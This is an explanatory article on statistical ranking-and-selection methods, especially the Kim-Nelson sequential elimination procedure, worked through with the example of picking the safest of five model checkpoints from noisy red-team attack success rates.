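# Choosing the safest of several AI models by sequential elimination: the Kim-Nelson indifference-zone procedure under noisy safety evaluations

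## What does it mean to guarantee a correct selection among candidate models?

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics for picking the best of several alternatives when every measurement of them is noisy. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) traces it to the crop and drug trials of the 1950s. From the 1990s on, it also became common in computer simulation, where engineers compare designs by running each one many times. Seong-Hee Kim and Barry Nelson published one of its standard tools, the Kim-Nelson procedure, in 2001. The procedure measures all the alternatives in rounds and drops those that have fallen clearly behind. It picks the best with a probability that the user chooses beforehand, provided the best leads by at least a margin that the user also chooses. AI developers face the same kind of problem when they want to release the safest of several versions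 of a model.

Suppose a developer has five checkpoints (snapshots of one model saved at different points in its training) and can ship only one. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find out how it fails, send each checkpoint prompts that ask for harmful help. The attacks' true success rates on the five checkpoints are 8, 10, 12, 18 and 25 percent, but the evaluators don't know these numbers.

Each checkpoint is a candidate, and k is the number of candidates, here five. A judge, which may be a person, a set of rules or another model, reads each response and decides whether the attack achieved its goal. The safety score is 1 if the attack failed and 0 if it succeeded, so higher means safer. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge marks as achieved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that an observed rate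 only estimates the probability of success over a whole population of possible attacks. A developer wants to compare these probabilities.

The checkpoints also have to be tested in the same way. Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads. VentureBeat reported that in one setting, without safeguards, a single attempt against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6 percent. If red-teamers attack one checkpoint once per goal and another 200 times, more data won't make the two rates comparable. So in the example every attack is a single attempt, the judge is the same throughout, and the evaluators draw a fresh random set of prompts for each checkpoint.

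A candidate's mean, μ, is the average score it would get over infinitely many prompts. For the checkpoint with the 8 percent attack success rate, μ is 0.92. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance of single scores from the mean, and its square root, σ, is the standard deviation. When every score is 0 or 1, the variance is μ(1 − μ). Evaluators see only the average of n scores, a noisy estimate of μ that varies between batches of prompts with a standard deviation of σ/√n, called the standard error. With 100 prompts, the best checkpoint's standard error is √(0.0736/100), or 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than its 2-point lead over the runner-up.

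A comparison is noisier than a single average because both averages vary by chance. The difference between the two best checkpoints has a standard error of √((0.0736 + 0.0900)/100), about 4.0 points, so the true lead is only half a standard error. Averages of 100 scores roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, which gives the chances in the last column below (counting a tie as half).

| Checkpoint | Attack success rate | Mean safety score | Variance | Standard error, 100 prompts | Chance of outscoring A |
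|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 0.92 | 0.0736 | 2.7 points | – |
| B | 10% | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 3.0 points | 31% |
| C | 12% | 0.88 | 0.1056 | 3.2 points | 17% |
| D | 18% | 0.82 | 0.1476 | 3.8 points | 2% |
| E | 25% | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 4.3 points | under 0.1% |

A has to beat all four other checkpoints, which happens about 61 percent of the time under the same approximation. A developer who runs 500 evaluations and ships the top scorer therefore ships the wrong checkpoint roughly four times in ten.

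These rates, between 8 and 25 percent, are realistic, though high for a well-defended model in late 2026. In a November 2026 competition on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, break rates per attempt ran from 0.3 to 11.4 percent across 24 models. But *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44 percent of 1,849 prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16 percent and the best two under 1 percent.

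### Why a test for differences is not enough

The classical way to compare five noisy averages is a test of homogeneity, which assumes that all the means are equal, μ₁ = μ₂ = … = μ₅, and checks whether the data are too uneven to fit that assumption. Milton and Rizvi call this often inadequate when the goal is to identify the best drug or the best fertilizer, and the same problem arises with the five checkpoints. With 100 prompts each, a standard chi-squared test at the 5 percent level rejects equality about nine times in ten, mostly because checkpoint E is so bad. The developer already had little reason to doubt that the checkpoints differ, and still picks the wrong one four times in ten.

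No fixed number of prompts can guarantee the developer a 95 percent chance of finding the single best checkpoint whatever the true rates are. Suppose two checkpoints have attack success rates of 10.0 and 10.1 percent. With 10,000 prompts each, the better one comes out ahead only 59 percent of the time, and getting to 95 percent takes about 487,000 prompts each. If the gap were a tenth as large, they would need a hundred times as many prompts. The evaluators don't know the gap, so they can't know how many prompts they need.

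Hong and colleagues give the general reason. For any ordinary rule applied to a fixed number of scores, the probability of declaring A better than B changes smoothly as the true means move. A 95 percent guarantee requires that probability to be at least 95 percent when A is even slightly better and at most 5 percent when B is even slightly better. The probability would have to jump where the two means cross, which is impossible if it changes smoothly.

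### The indifference zone

Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, replaced the test of equal means with a problem of experimental design: how many observations does it take to rank the means correctly with a given probability, when certain differences between them are specified? His compromise was to stop asking for the impossible part. The experimenter names two numbers in advance. One is α, the error probability that the experimenter will tolerate. The other is δ, the smallest difference in mean score worth detecting. If μ₁ is the mean of the best candidate and μ₂ that of the runner-up, the guarantee reads:

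P(select the best candidate) ≥ 1 − α whenever μ₁ − μ₂ ≥ δ.

The left-hand side is the probability of correct selection. The target 1 − α must exceed 1/k, because choosing at random already achieves 1/k. The experimenter is indifferent between the best candidate and any other within δ of it, hence the name indifference zone. The guarantee covers the cases where the best leads by δ or more, which Chen calls the "preference zone" in *Restricted Subset Selection*.

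The 95 percent guarantee applies to the method over many repetitions. If a developer ran many selections that each had a clear leader, at most one in twenty would pick the wrong model. The guarantee is also purely comparative, so if all five checkpoints are unsafe, a correct selection returns the least unsafe of them.

Choosing δ requires a judgment about consequences that statistics can't supply. Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005), in *Statistical Selection of the Best System*, give the example of 25 inventory policies for a warehouse whose managers consider differences in expected profit below about $10,000 negligible. With pass-or-fail safety scores, δ = 0.02 means two extra successful attacks per hundred. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, try the same figure on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and treat two models as equivalent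 if their accuracy differs by less than two points. A margin was useful because, with enough questions and prompt variants, a test without one separated models in the middle of the ranking whose scores were almost the same.

Ignoring a two-point difference in accuracy is fairly harmless on a knowledge test, but on a safety test the harm depends a great deal on the candidates' attack success rates. Going from 8 to 10 percent means a quarter more successful attacks. Near the bottom of Gray Swan's range, the same δ would treat a model that breaks 0.3 percent of the time as equivalent to one that breaks 2.2 percent of the time, about seven times as often. A developer with strong candidates therefore needs a much smaller δ, which requires more evaluations.

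### What the guarantee costs in a single stage

Bechhofer's procedure takes n scores from every candidate and chooses the candidate with the highest average. The only difficult step is finding n. *Selecting the Best System* (Kim and Nelson, 2003) derives n for the easiest case, in which the scores are independent and normally distributed and all candidates share one known variance σ².

Call the average score of candidate i X̄ᵢ, and let candidate 1 be the best. Each average has variance σ²/n, so the difference X̄ᵢ − X̄₁ has standard deviation σ√(2/n). Subtract the true difference in means and divide by that standard deviation:

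Zᵢ = (X̄ᵢ − X̄₁ − (μᵢ − μ₁)) / (σ√(2/n)).

Each Zᵢ is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the true means are. Candidate 1 has the highest average exactly when Zᵢ < (μ₁ − μᵢ)/(σ√(2/n)) for every rival i. The right-hand side contains the unknown gap μ₁ − μᵢ, but the indifference zone supplies a floor for it. Every gap is at least δ, so it is enough that

Zᵢ < δ/(σ√(2/n)) for every rival i.

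Now let h be the number that all k − 1 of the Zᵢ stay below, together, with probability 1 − α. If n is large enough to make δ/(σ√(2/n)) at least h, the guarantee holds. Solving for n gives

n = 2h²σ²/δ², rounded up.

h is the 1 − α quantile of the largest of k − 1 standard normal variables. Each pair of these variables has a correlation of 1/2 because they all contain the same X̄₁, so an unlucky result for the best candidate helps all its rivals. For α = 0.05, h is 1.645 with two candidates, 2.16 with five and 2.42 with ten, so adding candidates only slowly raises the sample size n needed for each one. Reducing the margin δ raises n much faster, because n grows with 1/δ².

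Suppose the developer sets α = 0.05 and δ = 0.02 for the five checkpoints. Pass-or-fail scores with different means generally have different variances, so the developer has to choose one value for the formula. With checkpoint B's variance of 0.09, the formula gives 2 × 2.16² × 0.09/0.02², or about 2,100 prompts per checkpoint and 10,500 in all. With E's 0.1875, the largest in the table, it gives about 4,400 per checkpoint. Halving δ to 0.01 quadruples either figure.

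The derivation replaced every gap with δ, so it plans for the case where every rival is worse than the best by exactly δ, which statisticians call the slippage configuration. This is the hardest case that the guarantee covers for Bechhofer's procedure, since making a rival worse can only reduce its chance of beating the best. In the example, the attack success rates would be 8, 10, 10, 10 and 10 percent, and with 2,100 prompts each the procedure would find the best about 96 percent of the time. The extra point comes from the best checkpoint's variance being a little under 0.09. With the actual rates, only B is that close to the best, and the figure rises to nearly 99 percent.

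If the best model leads by less than δ, correct selection is no longer guaranteed. However, Kim and Nelson show that Bechhofer's procedure still selects a model within δ of the best with probability at least 1 − α, a property known as good selection.

Shanti Gupta's subset selection, from 1956, instead gives up the requirement of a single winner. Its guarantee holds for all possible means and any sample size, with no δ. The rule retains every candidate whose average is within hσ√(2/n) of the highest, with the same h as before, and the retained set contains the best candidate with probability at least 1 − α. The size of the set depends on the observed outcome, as Yang notes in *Some Results in the Theory of Subset Selection Procedures*. With 100 prompts per checkpoint and σ² = 0.09, the cutoff is 9.2 points, so the developer would usually be left with A, B and C, and sometimes D. This set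 fairly summarizes what 500 evaluations can show, but the developer still has to choose one checkpoint to ship.

Bechhofer's formula has two weaknesses in practice. It requires σ² before any data exist, and Kim and Nelson note that no single-stage procedure can deliver the guarantee when the variances are unknown. It also assigns every candidate the same number of prompts. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the same practice in human evaluation of language models, where the usual protocol runs every model through the entire benchmark, even those clearly out of contention. After 100 prompts, checkpoint E has less than one chance in a thousand of outscoring A. Bechhofer's procedure still gives it 2,000 more, most of which could be avoided by a procedure that eliminates candidates along the way.

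## How does the Kim-Nelson procedure sample and eliminate candidates?

To stop wasting prompts on checkpoint E, the evaluators can eliminate checkpoints as they sample, but they need a cutoff lenient enough to keep the error below α over all their looks at the data together. The cutoff in Gupta's subset rule allows for only one look. If they reapplied it after every few more prompts, discarding checkpoints until one remained, each further look would give the best checkpoint another chance to be eliminated by bad luck. Nelson (2022), in *Let's Do Ranking & Selection*, warns against repeating the rule this way because it doesn't control the overall error. If two checkpoints were equally safe and the evaluators kept applying a single-look cutoff after every prompt, one of them would be certain to fall below it eventually.

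### From Paulson to Kim and Nelson

Goldsman and colleagues credit the first sequential procedure designed for selection to Paulson (1964), in *A Sequential Procedure for Selecting the Population with the Largest Mean*. Paulson assumed normally distributed scores with the same variance σ² for every candidate, and treated both the case where the experimenter knows σ² and the case where it is unknown. When σ² is known, each round r adds one new score for every surviving candidate. A candidate then stays in only if its average so far is within

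max{0, a/r − λ}

of the highest average among the survivors. The experimenter chooses λ somewhere between 0 and δ, and a is then ln((k−1)/α) × σ²/(δ−λ). Early on, the allowance a/r − λ is so large that hardly anything can go out. It shrinks with every round and reaches zero at round a/λ, after which only the leader can stay.

Hong and colleagues derive this rule from Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a method from the 1940s that keeps sampling until the evidence for one of two hypotheses is strong enough. For each pair of candidates, the hypotheses are that the first is better than the second by at least δ and that it is worse by at least δ. Paulson's procedure runs all these tests at once. As soon as a candidate loses one test, the procedure stops every other test involving that candidate.

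A small λ eliminates clearly inferior candidates sooner, but it can make a contest between two nearly tied candidates much longer. Paulson recommended λ = δ/4, according to *The tradeoff between sampling and switching* (Hong and Nelson, 2005). For five checkpoints with σ² = 0.09, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, that makes a about 26.3, and the allowance reaches zero after about 5,260 rounds. With λ = δ/2, a rises to 39.4, but the allowance reaches zero after about 3,940 rounds, the lowest maximum that Paulson's formula permits.

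Nelson shows a run of Paulson's procedure, with λ = δ/2, on eleven artificial alternatives. Their true means were spaced 0.1 apart, δ was also 0.1, and every score had a standard deviation of 2. The procedure eliminated the worst alternative in round 422 and the runner-up in round 2,035. The order of elimination mostly followed the true ranking, though the third-worst alternative outlasted the two ranked just above it. The run used about 11,100 scores, about half as many as sampling all eleven until the end would have required.

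Fabian (1974), in *Note on Anderson's Sequential Procedures with Triangular Boundary*, improved Paulson's bounds with simple expressions for the probability of a correct decision. When λ = δ/2, Fabian's bound on the chance of wrongly dropping the best candidate in one pairwise comparison is exactly half of Paulson's. The logarithm in the formula for a then becomes ln((k−1)/(2α)), which for the five checkpoints is 3.69 instead of 4.38, so the longest possible run is 16 percent shorter. Hartmann (1988, 1991) built a bound of this kind into Paulson's procedure and divided the error among the rivals a little more efficiently. For α = 0.05 and four rivals, Hartmann's version allows an error of 1.27 percent per rival, compared with 1.25 percent under Paulson's equal split of α.

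All of these procedures still required every candidate to have the same variance. The five checkpoints don't meet that requirement, since E's variance is two and a half times A's. *A fully sequential procedure for indifference-zone selection in simulation* (Kim and Nelson, 2001) removed the requirement and also let the alternatives share random inputs, as when several simulated warehouses face the same sequence of customer orders. Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016) call it the major milestone in bringing Paulson's approach to computer simulation.

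### The algorithm

The user chooses α, δ and the first-stage sample size n0, which must be at least 2. Xᵢⱼ is candidate i's score in round j, and X̄ᵢ(r) is its average over the first r rounds. In their 2003 tutorial, Kim and Nelson describe the procedure in four steps.

1. Compute two constants:

   η = ½[(2α/(k−1))^(−2/(n0−1)) − 1] and h² = 2η(n0−1).

2. Give every candidate n0 evaluations. For every pair of candidates i and l, compute the sample variance of their paired differences:

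   S²ᵢₗ = (1/(n0−1)) × Σⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − Xₗⱼ − [X̄ᵢ(n0) − X̄ₗ(n0)])², summing over rounds 1 to n0.

   Set r = n0.

3. For every pair of survivors, compute the tolerance

   Wᵢₗ(r) = max{0, (δ/2r)(h²S²ᵢₗ/δ² − r)}.

   Keep candidate i only if X̄ᵢ(r) ≥ X̄ₗ(r) − Wᵢₗ(r) for every other survivor l.

4. If one candidate remains, select it. Otherwise give each survivor one more evaluation, increase r by 1 and go back to step 3.

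The constant h², which is unrelated to the h in Bechhofer's formula, sets how cautious the procedure is. It depends on α, k and n0, but not on δ or on any score, so the developer can compute it before running any prompts. In the expression 2α/(k−1), the k−1 divides the permitted error equally among the best candidate's rivals, and the 2 comes from Fabian's halved bound. Kim and Nelson returned to the equal split because it holds no matter how the candidates' scores depend on one another, which they needed to allow shared inputs.

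The exponent accounts for the unknown variances. Kim and Nelson point out that putting estimated variances into Paulson's formula would not necessarily preserve its guarantee, because an estimate that is too low could eliminate candidates too soon. Their procedure therefore uses a larger h², which increases as the number of first-stage rounds, n0, decreases. For five candidates and α = 0.05, h² would be 2 ln(40), or 7.38, if the variances were known. It is 7.66 with n0 = 100, 7.96 with n0 = 50, and 11.43 with n0 = 10, which is 55 percent above the known-variance value. With the minimum of n0 = 2, it is 1,599, which makes the minimum impractical. But n0 can also be too large, because no candidate can be eliminated until the first stage ends, however bad it is.

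As in Bechhofer's formula, extra candidates cost little: going from five to ten with n0 = 50 raises h² from 7.96 to 9.88.

S² measures how noisy the comparison between two candidates is. The procedure calculates it from the differences in their scores instead of adding their separate variances. Suppose that in the first 50 rounds checkpoint A fails 4 times and E fails 12 times, with one round in which both fail. A then outscores E in 11 rounds, E outscores A in 3, and the other 36 are level. The differences average 0.16 and their variance is 0.260, close to the true value of 0.261. When candidates answer the same prompts, S² reflects any tendency to fail together, but in this example each checkpoint gets its own random prompts.

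The tolerance W is how far one candidate's average may trail another's before the procedure drops it. While it is positive, it can also take the form

W(r) = h²S²/(2δr) − δ/2.

The tolerance is larger for noisier pairs and shrinks with each round. Subtracting δ/2 makes it reach zero at round h²S²/δ². Without that subtraction, it would never reach zero, and two nearly equal candidates could keep being sampled almost indefinitely.

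The Kim-Nelson procedure checks for eliminations after every round, so it needs a wider tolerance at first than Gupta's rule, which checks only once. If two of the five checkpoints each have a variance of 0.09, Gupta's cutoff after 100 prompts is 9.2 percentage points, while the Kim-Nelson tolerance at round 100 is 34.8 points. After 1,000 prompts, Gupta's cutoff is 2.9 points and the Kim-Nelson tolerance is 2.6. The Kim-Nelson procedure therefore eliminates very few checkpoints early on, when averages are most erratic, and later becomes slightly stricter than Gupta's rule.

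The screening rule compares each candidate with every other survivor, not just the leader. Because each pair has its own S², a candidate in second or third place may be the one that eliminates a weaker candidate, if the comparison between those two is less noisy. All comparisons in a round use the survivors from the start of that round, so a candidate that is eliminated in a round can still eliminate another in the same round. The rule only eliminates candidates, and the last one left is the winner.

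The procedure nearly always has to stop once every remaining tolerance is zero, because any lead is then enough to eliminate the trailing candidate. With pass-or-fail scores, however, two candidates can have exactly the same average. The rule then keeps both, and the evaluators run further rounds until the tie breaks.

### The triangle

The rule is easier to picture with totals instead of averages. Take two candidates and keep a running sum of their paired differences, D(r), which goes up by 1 whenever A passes and E fails, down by 1 whenever the reverse happens, and otherwise stays put. Multiplying the tolerance by r gives the limits for this sum. Both candidates survive as long as D(r) stays between

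−(h²S²/(2δ) − rδ/2) and +(h²S²/(2δ) − rδ/2).

On a graph with rounds along the horizontal axis, the upper limit is a straight line that starts at h²S²/(2δ) and falls by δ/2 each round. The lower limit is its mirror image below the axis. The two lines meet at round h²S²/δ², and the triangle between them is the continuation region. If D(r) crosses the upper limit, the procedure drops E, and if it crosses the lower limit, the procedure drops A. Screening starts at round n0, the end of the first stage, so a crossing that has reversed by then has no effect.

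For A and E, with h² = 7.96 and S² at its true value of 0.2611, the upper line starts at 52.0 and falls by 1 every hundred rounds. A's true lead over E is 0.17, so D(r) rises by an average of 17 every hundred rounds and, at that rate, reaches the line at about round 289. For A and B, the line starts lower, at 32.6, because their scores are less noisy. But D(r) rises by an average of only 2 every hundred rounds, so it takes far longer to reach the line, and random noise has many more rounds in which to affect its path.

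Halving δ doubles the triangle's starting height and halves the rate at which it narrows, so its length grows by a factor of four, as in Bechhofer's formula.

### The five checkpoints at round 300

Now take all five checkpoints, with α = 0.05, δ = 0.02, n0 = 50 and independent prompts. The constants are

η = ½[(0.025)^(−2/49) − 1] = 0.0812 and h² = 2 × 0.0812 × 49 ≈ 7.96.

The table below gives A's tolerance against each rival at three points. It uses the true variances instead of estimates, so the figures in an actual run would differ slightly.

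| Pair | True gap | S² | Tolerance, round 50 | Tolerance, round 300 | Tolerance, round 1,000 | Triangle closes near round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.02 | 0.1636 | 0.641 | 0.099 | 0.023 | 3,257 |
| A and C | 0.04 | 0.1792 | 0.703 | 0.109 | 0.026 | 3,567 |
| A and D | 0.10 | 0.2212 | 0.871 | 0.137 | 0.034 | 4,403 |
| A and E | 0.17 | 0.2611 | 1.029 | 0.163 | 0.042 | 5,197 |

At round 50, when the procedure first screens candidates, A would have to lead E by more than 1.029 to eliminate it. That is impossible because two pass-or-fail averages can't differ by more than 1. A couldn't have eliminated E any earlier either, so the 50-round first stage adds no extra rounds here.

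By round 300 the situation is different. Suppose the observed rates match the true ones, so that attacks have succeeded 24 times against A, 30 times against B and 75 times against E. The tolerance for A and E is

7.96 × 0.2611/(2 × 0.02 × 300) − 0.01 ≈ 0.163.

The observed gap is 51/300, or 0.17, so E is out. For A and B the tolerance is

7.96 × 0.1636/(2 × 0.02 × 300) − 0.01 ≈ 0.099,

and the observed gap is only 0.02, so both stay. C and D also survive, with gaps of 0.04 and 0.10 against tolerances of 0.109 and 0.137.

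E is only narrowly eliminated at round 300. Its observed gap exceeds the tolerance by less than one percentage point, and the standard error of that gap with 300 prompts is about 3 points. In some runs E would be eliminated well before round 300, and in others it would last another hundred rounds or so. Bechhofer's procedure would test E on at least about 2,100 prompts in every run.

The tolerance keeps shrinking, and at round 1,000 it is smaller than the true gap between A and every rival except B. For A and B, the tolerance is 0.023 and the true gap is 0.02. Most of the later evaluations therefore go to these two checkpoints, which are the hardest to tell apart.

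### Who gets the next evaluation?

In each round, the procedure evaluates every surviving candidate exactly once and skips those already eliminated. It gives no extra evaluations to the leader, the closest challenger or the candidate with the noisiest scores. The survivors need equal numbers of evaluations because the procedure compares their scores in pairs from the same round.

Many adaptive methods spread evaluations across models more gradually. One rule that Zouhar and colleagues study picks the next model to evaluate with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With five models, the leader would get about 44 percent of the new evaluations and the last-place model about 9 percent. Their proof that such a rule eventually finds the true ranking requires every model to keep some fixed minimum chance of selection, so that a good model with a bad start can recover.

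Elimination in the Kim-Nelson procedure is permanent. If A does badly in its first few hundred rounds and is eliminated, no later evidence can bring it back, so the error allowance α has to cover every such elimination caused by bad luck. Permanent elimination also lets the developer remove a checkpoint from the evaluation schedule for good.

The variance estimates are permanent too. In the basic version, S² is calculated from the first n0 rounds and never updated. Suppose A fails only 2 of its first 50 prompts and B only 3, never in the same round. S² for the pair is then 0.102 instead of 0.164, and their triangle closes near round 2,020 instead of 3,257. Even if a thousand further rounds showed that both checkpoints fail more often than that, the procedure would still use the shorter triangle. Its only protection against such a low estimate is the extra caution already in h². Kim and Nelson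 later developed KN++, which updates the variance estimate as more data come in (Malone, Kim and colleagues, 2005, *Performance of Variance Updating Ranking and Selection Procedures*).

After the first stage, the Kim-Nelson procedure switches to a different candidate for each new score. Hong and Nelson note in their 2005 paper that in computer simulation, a switch can take orders of magnitude more computing effort than the score. A developer whose hardware can hold only one checkpoint at a time would have the same problem. Hong and Nelson's alternative takes the candidate that leads after the first stage and immediately collects all the samples that candidate could need. It then tests the rivals against that candidate one at a time, stopping on each as soon as the result is clear. After the first stage, this needs at most one switch per candidate. When all the surviving checkpoints are already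 running side by side, switching takes very little effort, so there is less reason to depart from the original procedure.

### A worked example with real elimination times

Kim and Nelson ran the procedure on five inventory policies in their 2003 tutorial. Each policy has a stock level that triggers a new order and a level to restock to, and each observation is the average monthly cost over 30 simulated months. Lower costs are better, so the signs are reversed. They chose δ = $1 thousand, n0 = 10 and α = 0.05. The true expected costs can be calculated for this model, so the answer can be checked.

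Kim and Nelson compared their procedure with NSGS, a two-stage procedure that Nelson and colleagues published in 2001. NSGS allots half of α to a single round of screening after the first n0 observations and the other half to a second stage, in which each remaining candidate gets a total of (hS/δ)² observations, rounded up. Here S² is the candidate's own first-stage variance, and h is a constant from Rinott's 1978 two-stage procedure. NSGS eliminates no candidates during the second stage and selects the one with the best average at the end.

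| Policy | True expected cost ($ thousand) | Observations, Kim-Nelson | Observations, NSGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114.2 | 98 | 209 |
| 2 | 112.7 | 98 | 349 |
| 3 | 130.6 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 130.7 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 147.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 232 | 588 |

Both procedures correctly chose policy 2. The Kim-Nelson procedure dropped policies 4 and 5 at the first screening, policy 3 after 16 observations and policy 1 after 98. NSGS removed policy 3 immediately because it screens only once before the second stage, which allows a tighter screen. But it then took hundreds of observations of policies 1 and 2 without checking whether one of them could already be eliminated. This accounts for almost all of the difference between the Kim-Nelson total of 232 observations and the NSGS total of 588.

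When the procedure eliminated policy 1, that policy's average cost was $114,274 and policy 2's was $113,612. The observed gap of $662 was less than half the true gap of $1,434, and also less than δ. The procedure can eliminate a candidate on an observed gap smaller than δ because the tolerance falls below δ in the later rounds.

These totals come from one run and would differ with another set of random numbers. In *An Indifference-Zone Selection Procedure with Minimum Switching and Sequential Sampling*, Hong and Nelson (2003) ran 1,000 complete selections among the same five policies, comparing against Rinott's two-stage procedure. The results agreed with their experiments on artificial normal data, in which the Kim-Nelson procedure needed fewer observations on average than Rinott's, especially when the alternatives' means were well spread out.

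## Why does the guarantee hold, and what exactly does it promise?

Kim and Nelson proved that their procedure, despite using fewer observations than Rinott's, still finds the best candidate as often as its user asked if scores are normally distributed and the best candidate leads by at least δ. They considered the candidates in pairs, treated the running score difference of each pair as a random path inside the triangle, and worked out how often such a path leaves on the wrong side.

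### Splitting the contest into pairs

The procedure selects the wrong checkpoint only if it drops the best one, A, at some point. Some rival must then have beaten A in their direct comparison, meaning that the sum of their paired differences, D(r), crossed the limit on the rival's side first. Now imagine that each rival had faced A alone, with exactly the same scores. If A goes out of the full contest, A also loses at least one of these k − 1 two-way contests. This gives the inequality that Kim and Nelson start from:

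P(wrong selection) ≤ P(B beats A alone) + P(C beats A alone) + …,

with one term for each rival. If every term is at most α/(k−1), the total is at most α. For five checkpoints and α = 0.05, each rival may have a 1.25 percent chance of beating A.

The inequality is a form of Bonferroni's. It holds even if different checkpoints' scores depend on one another, in any way, and the scores don't have to be normally distributed. It does assume that a checkpoint's scores don't depend on which other checkpoints remain.

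### From sums to a random path

The next step replaces the sum D(r) with a Brownian motion, which mathematicians understand better. A Brownian motion is a continuous random path whose movements over separate stretches of time are independent and normally distributed. Its drift is its average rise per unit of time. If the scores are normal and the rounds are independent, D(r) behaves exactly like a Brownian motion observed only at times 1, 2, 3 and so on. The drift is A's lead over the rival. The variance per round is σ², the variance of one paired difference, which S² estimates.

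A continuous path can cross a limit and come back between two rounds, and the procedure would miss the crossing. Missing it could help or hurt A, depending on which limit the path crossed. Jennison and colleagues showed in 1980, under very general conditions, that checking the path only at separate times never makes a wrong decision more likely than checking it continuously.

Suppose A is better, so the path drifts upward and A wins at the upper limit. At any given moment, this drift makes the path more likely to leave at the top than at the bottom, by some factor. A missed crossing changes the outcome only if the path then travels all the way to the other limit, and the upward trip is more likely than the downward trip by at least the same factor. Missed crossings therefore turn a loss for A into a win at least as often as they turn a win into a loss.

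This step assumes that scores are normally distributed and rounds are independent. Scores within a round may be related, as when all checkpoints answer the same prompt, because only the difference between two checkpoints' scores enters the sum. Pass-or-fail scores are not normally distributed, and prompts written as variations on one attack would make the rounds dependent.

### Leaving the triangle on the wrong side

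Suppose that A leads a rival by exactly δ and that S² is fixed for now. The path starts h²S²/(2δ) above the lower limit. Each round, the path rises by δ on average and the limit rises by δ/2, so the gap grows by an average of δ/2 per round.

A standard result gives the chance that a Brownian motion ever falls to a line that starts a distance a below it, when it pulls away from the line at rate m. The chance is exp(−2am/σ²). Putting in a = h²S²/(2δ) and m = δ/2 gives

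exp(−h²S²/(2σ²)).

Paulson's proof used a bound of this kind, and it counts too much. It includes paths that first left through the top, so that A had already won, and only later sank to the lower line. Fabian worked out the probability for the triangle itself, and the result is the bound that Kim and Nelson use for each pair:

P(rival beats A alone) ≤ ½ exp(−h²S²/(2σ²)).

The factor is exactly one half because two effects cancel. Let c be the height of the upper limit when the path leaves the triangle. With an upward drift of δ, the path is exp(2δc/σ²) times as likely to leave at the top as at the bottom at that moment. A path that leaves at the top is then 2c above the lower line, and by the standard result it later falls to that line with probability exp(−2δc/σ²). The product of these factors is 1, so paths that leave at the top and later fall to the lower line are as common as paths that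 leave at the bottom. Removing them halves the total probability of reaching the lower line.

The cancellation works only if the limits slope at δ/2, which is why that value appears in the Kim-Nelson tolerance. Fabian's theorem also covers slopes of δ/4, δ/6 and so on, with more terms in the formula. Pichitlamken, Nelson and Hong (2006) recommend δ/2 because it gives η in closed form. Their paper, *A sequential procedure for neighborhood selection-of-the-best in optimization via simulation*, generalizes the Kim-Nelson procedure to candidates that already have some evaluations.

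With known variances, when h² is 7.38 for the five checkpoints, the bound is ½ exp(−3.69), or each rival's 1.25 percent.

This step needs constant means and a lead of at least δ. A larger lead only pushes the path further from the lower limit. If the lead shrinks partway through, for example because the judge has changed, the path no longer has the single drift that the formula needs.

### Allowing for an estimated variance

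In practice S² comes from the first n0 rounds and may be too low. With n0 = 50, its standard deviation is about 20 percent of σ². Using h² = 7.96, the bound for one rival would be 0.93 percent if S² were exactly right, 2.07 percent if it were 20 percent too low, and 0.42 percent if it were 20 percent too high. The last two figures average 1.25 percent, which is above 0.93 percent because low estimates raise the bound more than high ones lower it. The larger h² makes up for this.

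The exact calculation averages over every value that S² could take. For normal scores, (n0−1)S²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n0−1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of n0−1 squared standard normal variables. Since h² = 2η(n0−1), the exponent in Fabian's bound is −η times this chi-squared variable. The average of the exponential is then (1+2η)^(−(n0−1)/2), and Kim and Nelson choose η to make the bound equal to each rival's share of the error:

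½(1+2η)^(−(n0−1)/2) = α/(k−1).

Solving for η gives the formula in the first step of the algorithm. The unknown σ² has dropped out, so the same η works whatever the variances are. Adding the k − 1 shares gives α, which completes the proof.

The averaging is valid only if S² carries no information about where the path goes. Kim and Nelson rely on Charles Stein's 1945 result that, for normal scores, the variance of the first n0 scores is independent of their sum and of every later score. That variance isn't independent of the path before round n0, so the procedure can't start screening earlier. For the same reason, the basic procedure never updates S². Zhong and Hong (2018), in *Fully Sequential Ranking and Selection Procedures with PAC Guarantee*, note that this generally prevents many fully sequential procedures from updating their variances. With pass-or-fail scores the independence fails,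 because a checkpoint that gets lucky in the first stage shows both a high average and a low variance.

### Why the true error is usually below α

The sum over pairs counts some failures more than once. If A scores badly by chance, several rivals may pass it at the same time, and the bound adds their probabilities of doing so. It also includes rivals that another checkpoint would already have eliminated.

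Bechhofer's procedure avoids the double counting by using the joint distribution of all the comparisons. If it added up pairwise errors instead, h would rise from 2.16 to 2.24 for five checkpoints, and each checkpoint would need about 8 percent more prompts. With ten candidates, each would need about 10 percent more. *Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures Using Properties of Multidimensional Brownian Motion* (Dieker and Kim, 2021) says that the bound becomes a poor approximation when there are many candidates, and that the Kim-Nelson procedure therefore takes many more observations than it needs.

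*Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) identifies a larger source of slack, which is the difference between the worst case and the typical case. No indifference-zone procedure can avoid it, because the guarantee has to hold even when every rival trails the best model by exactly δ.

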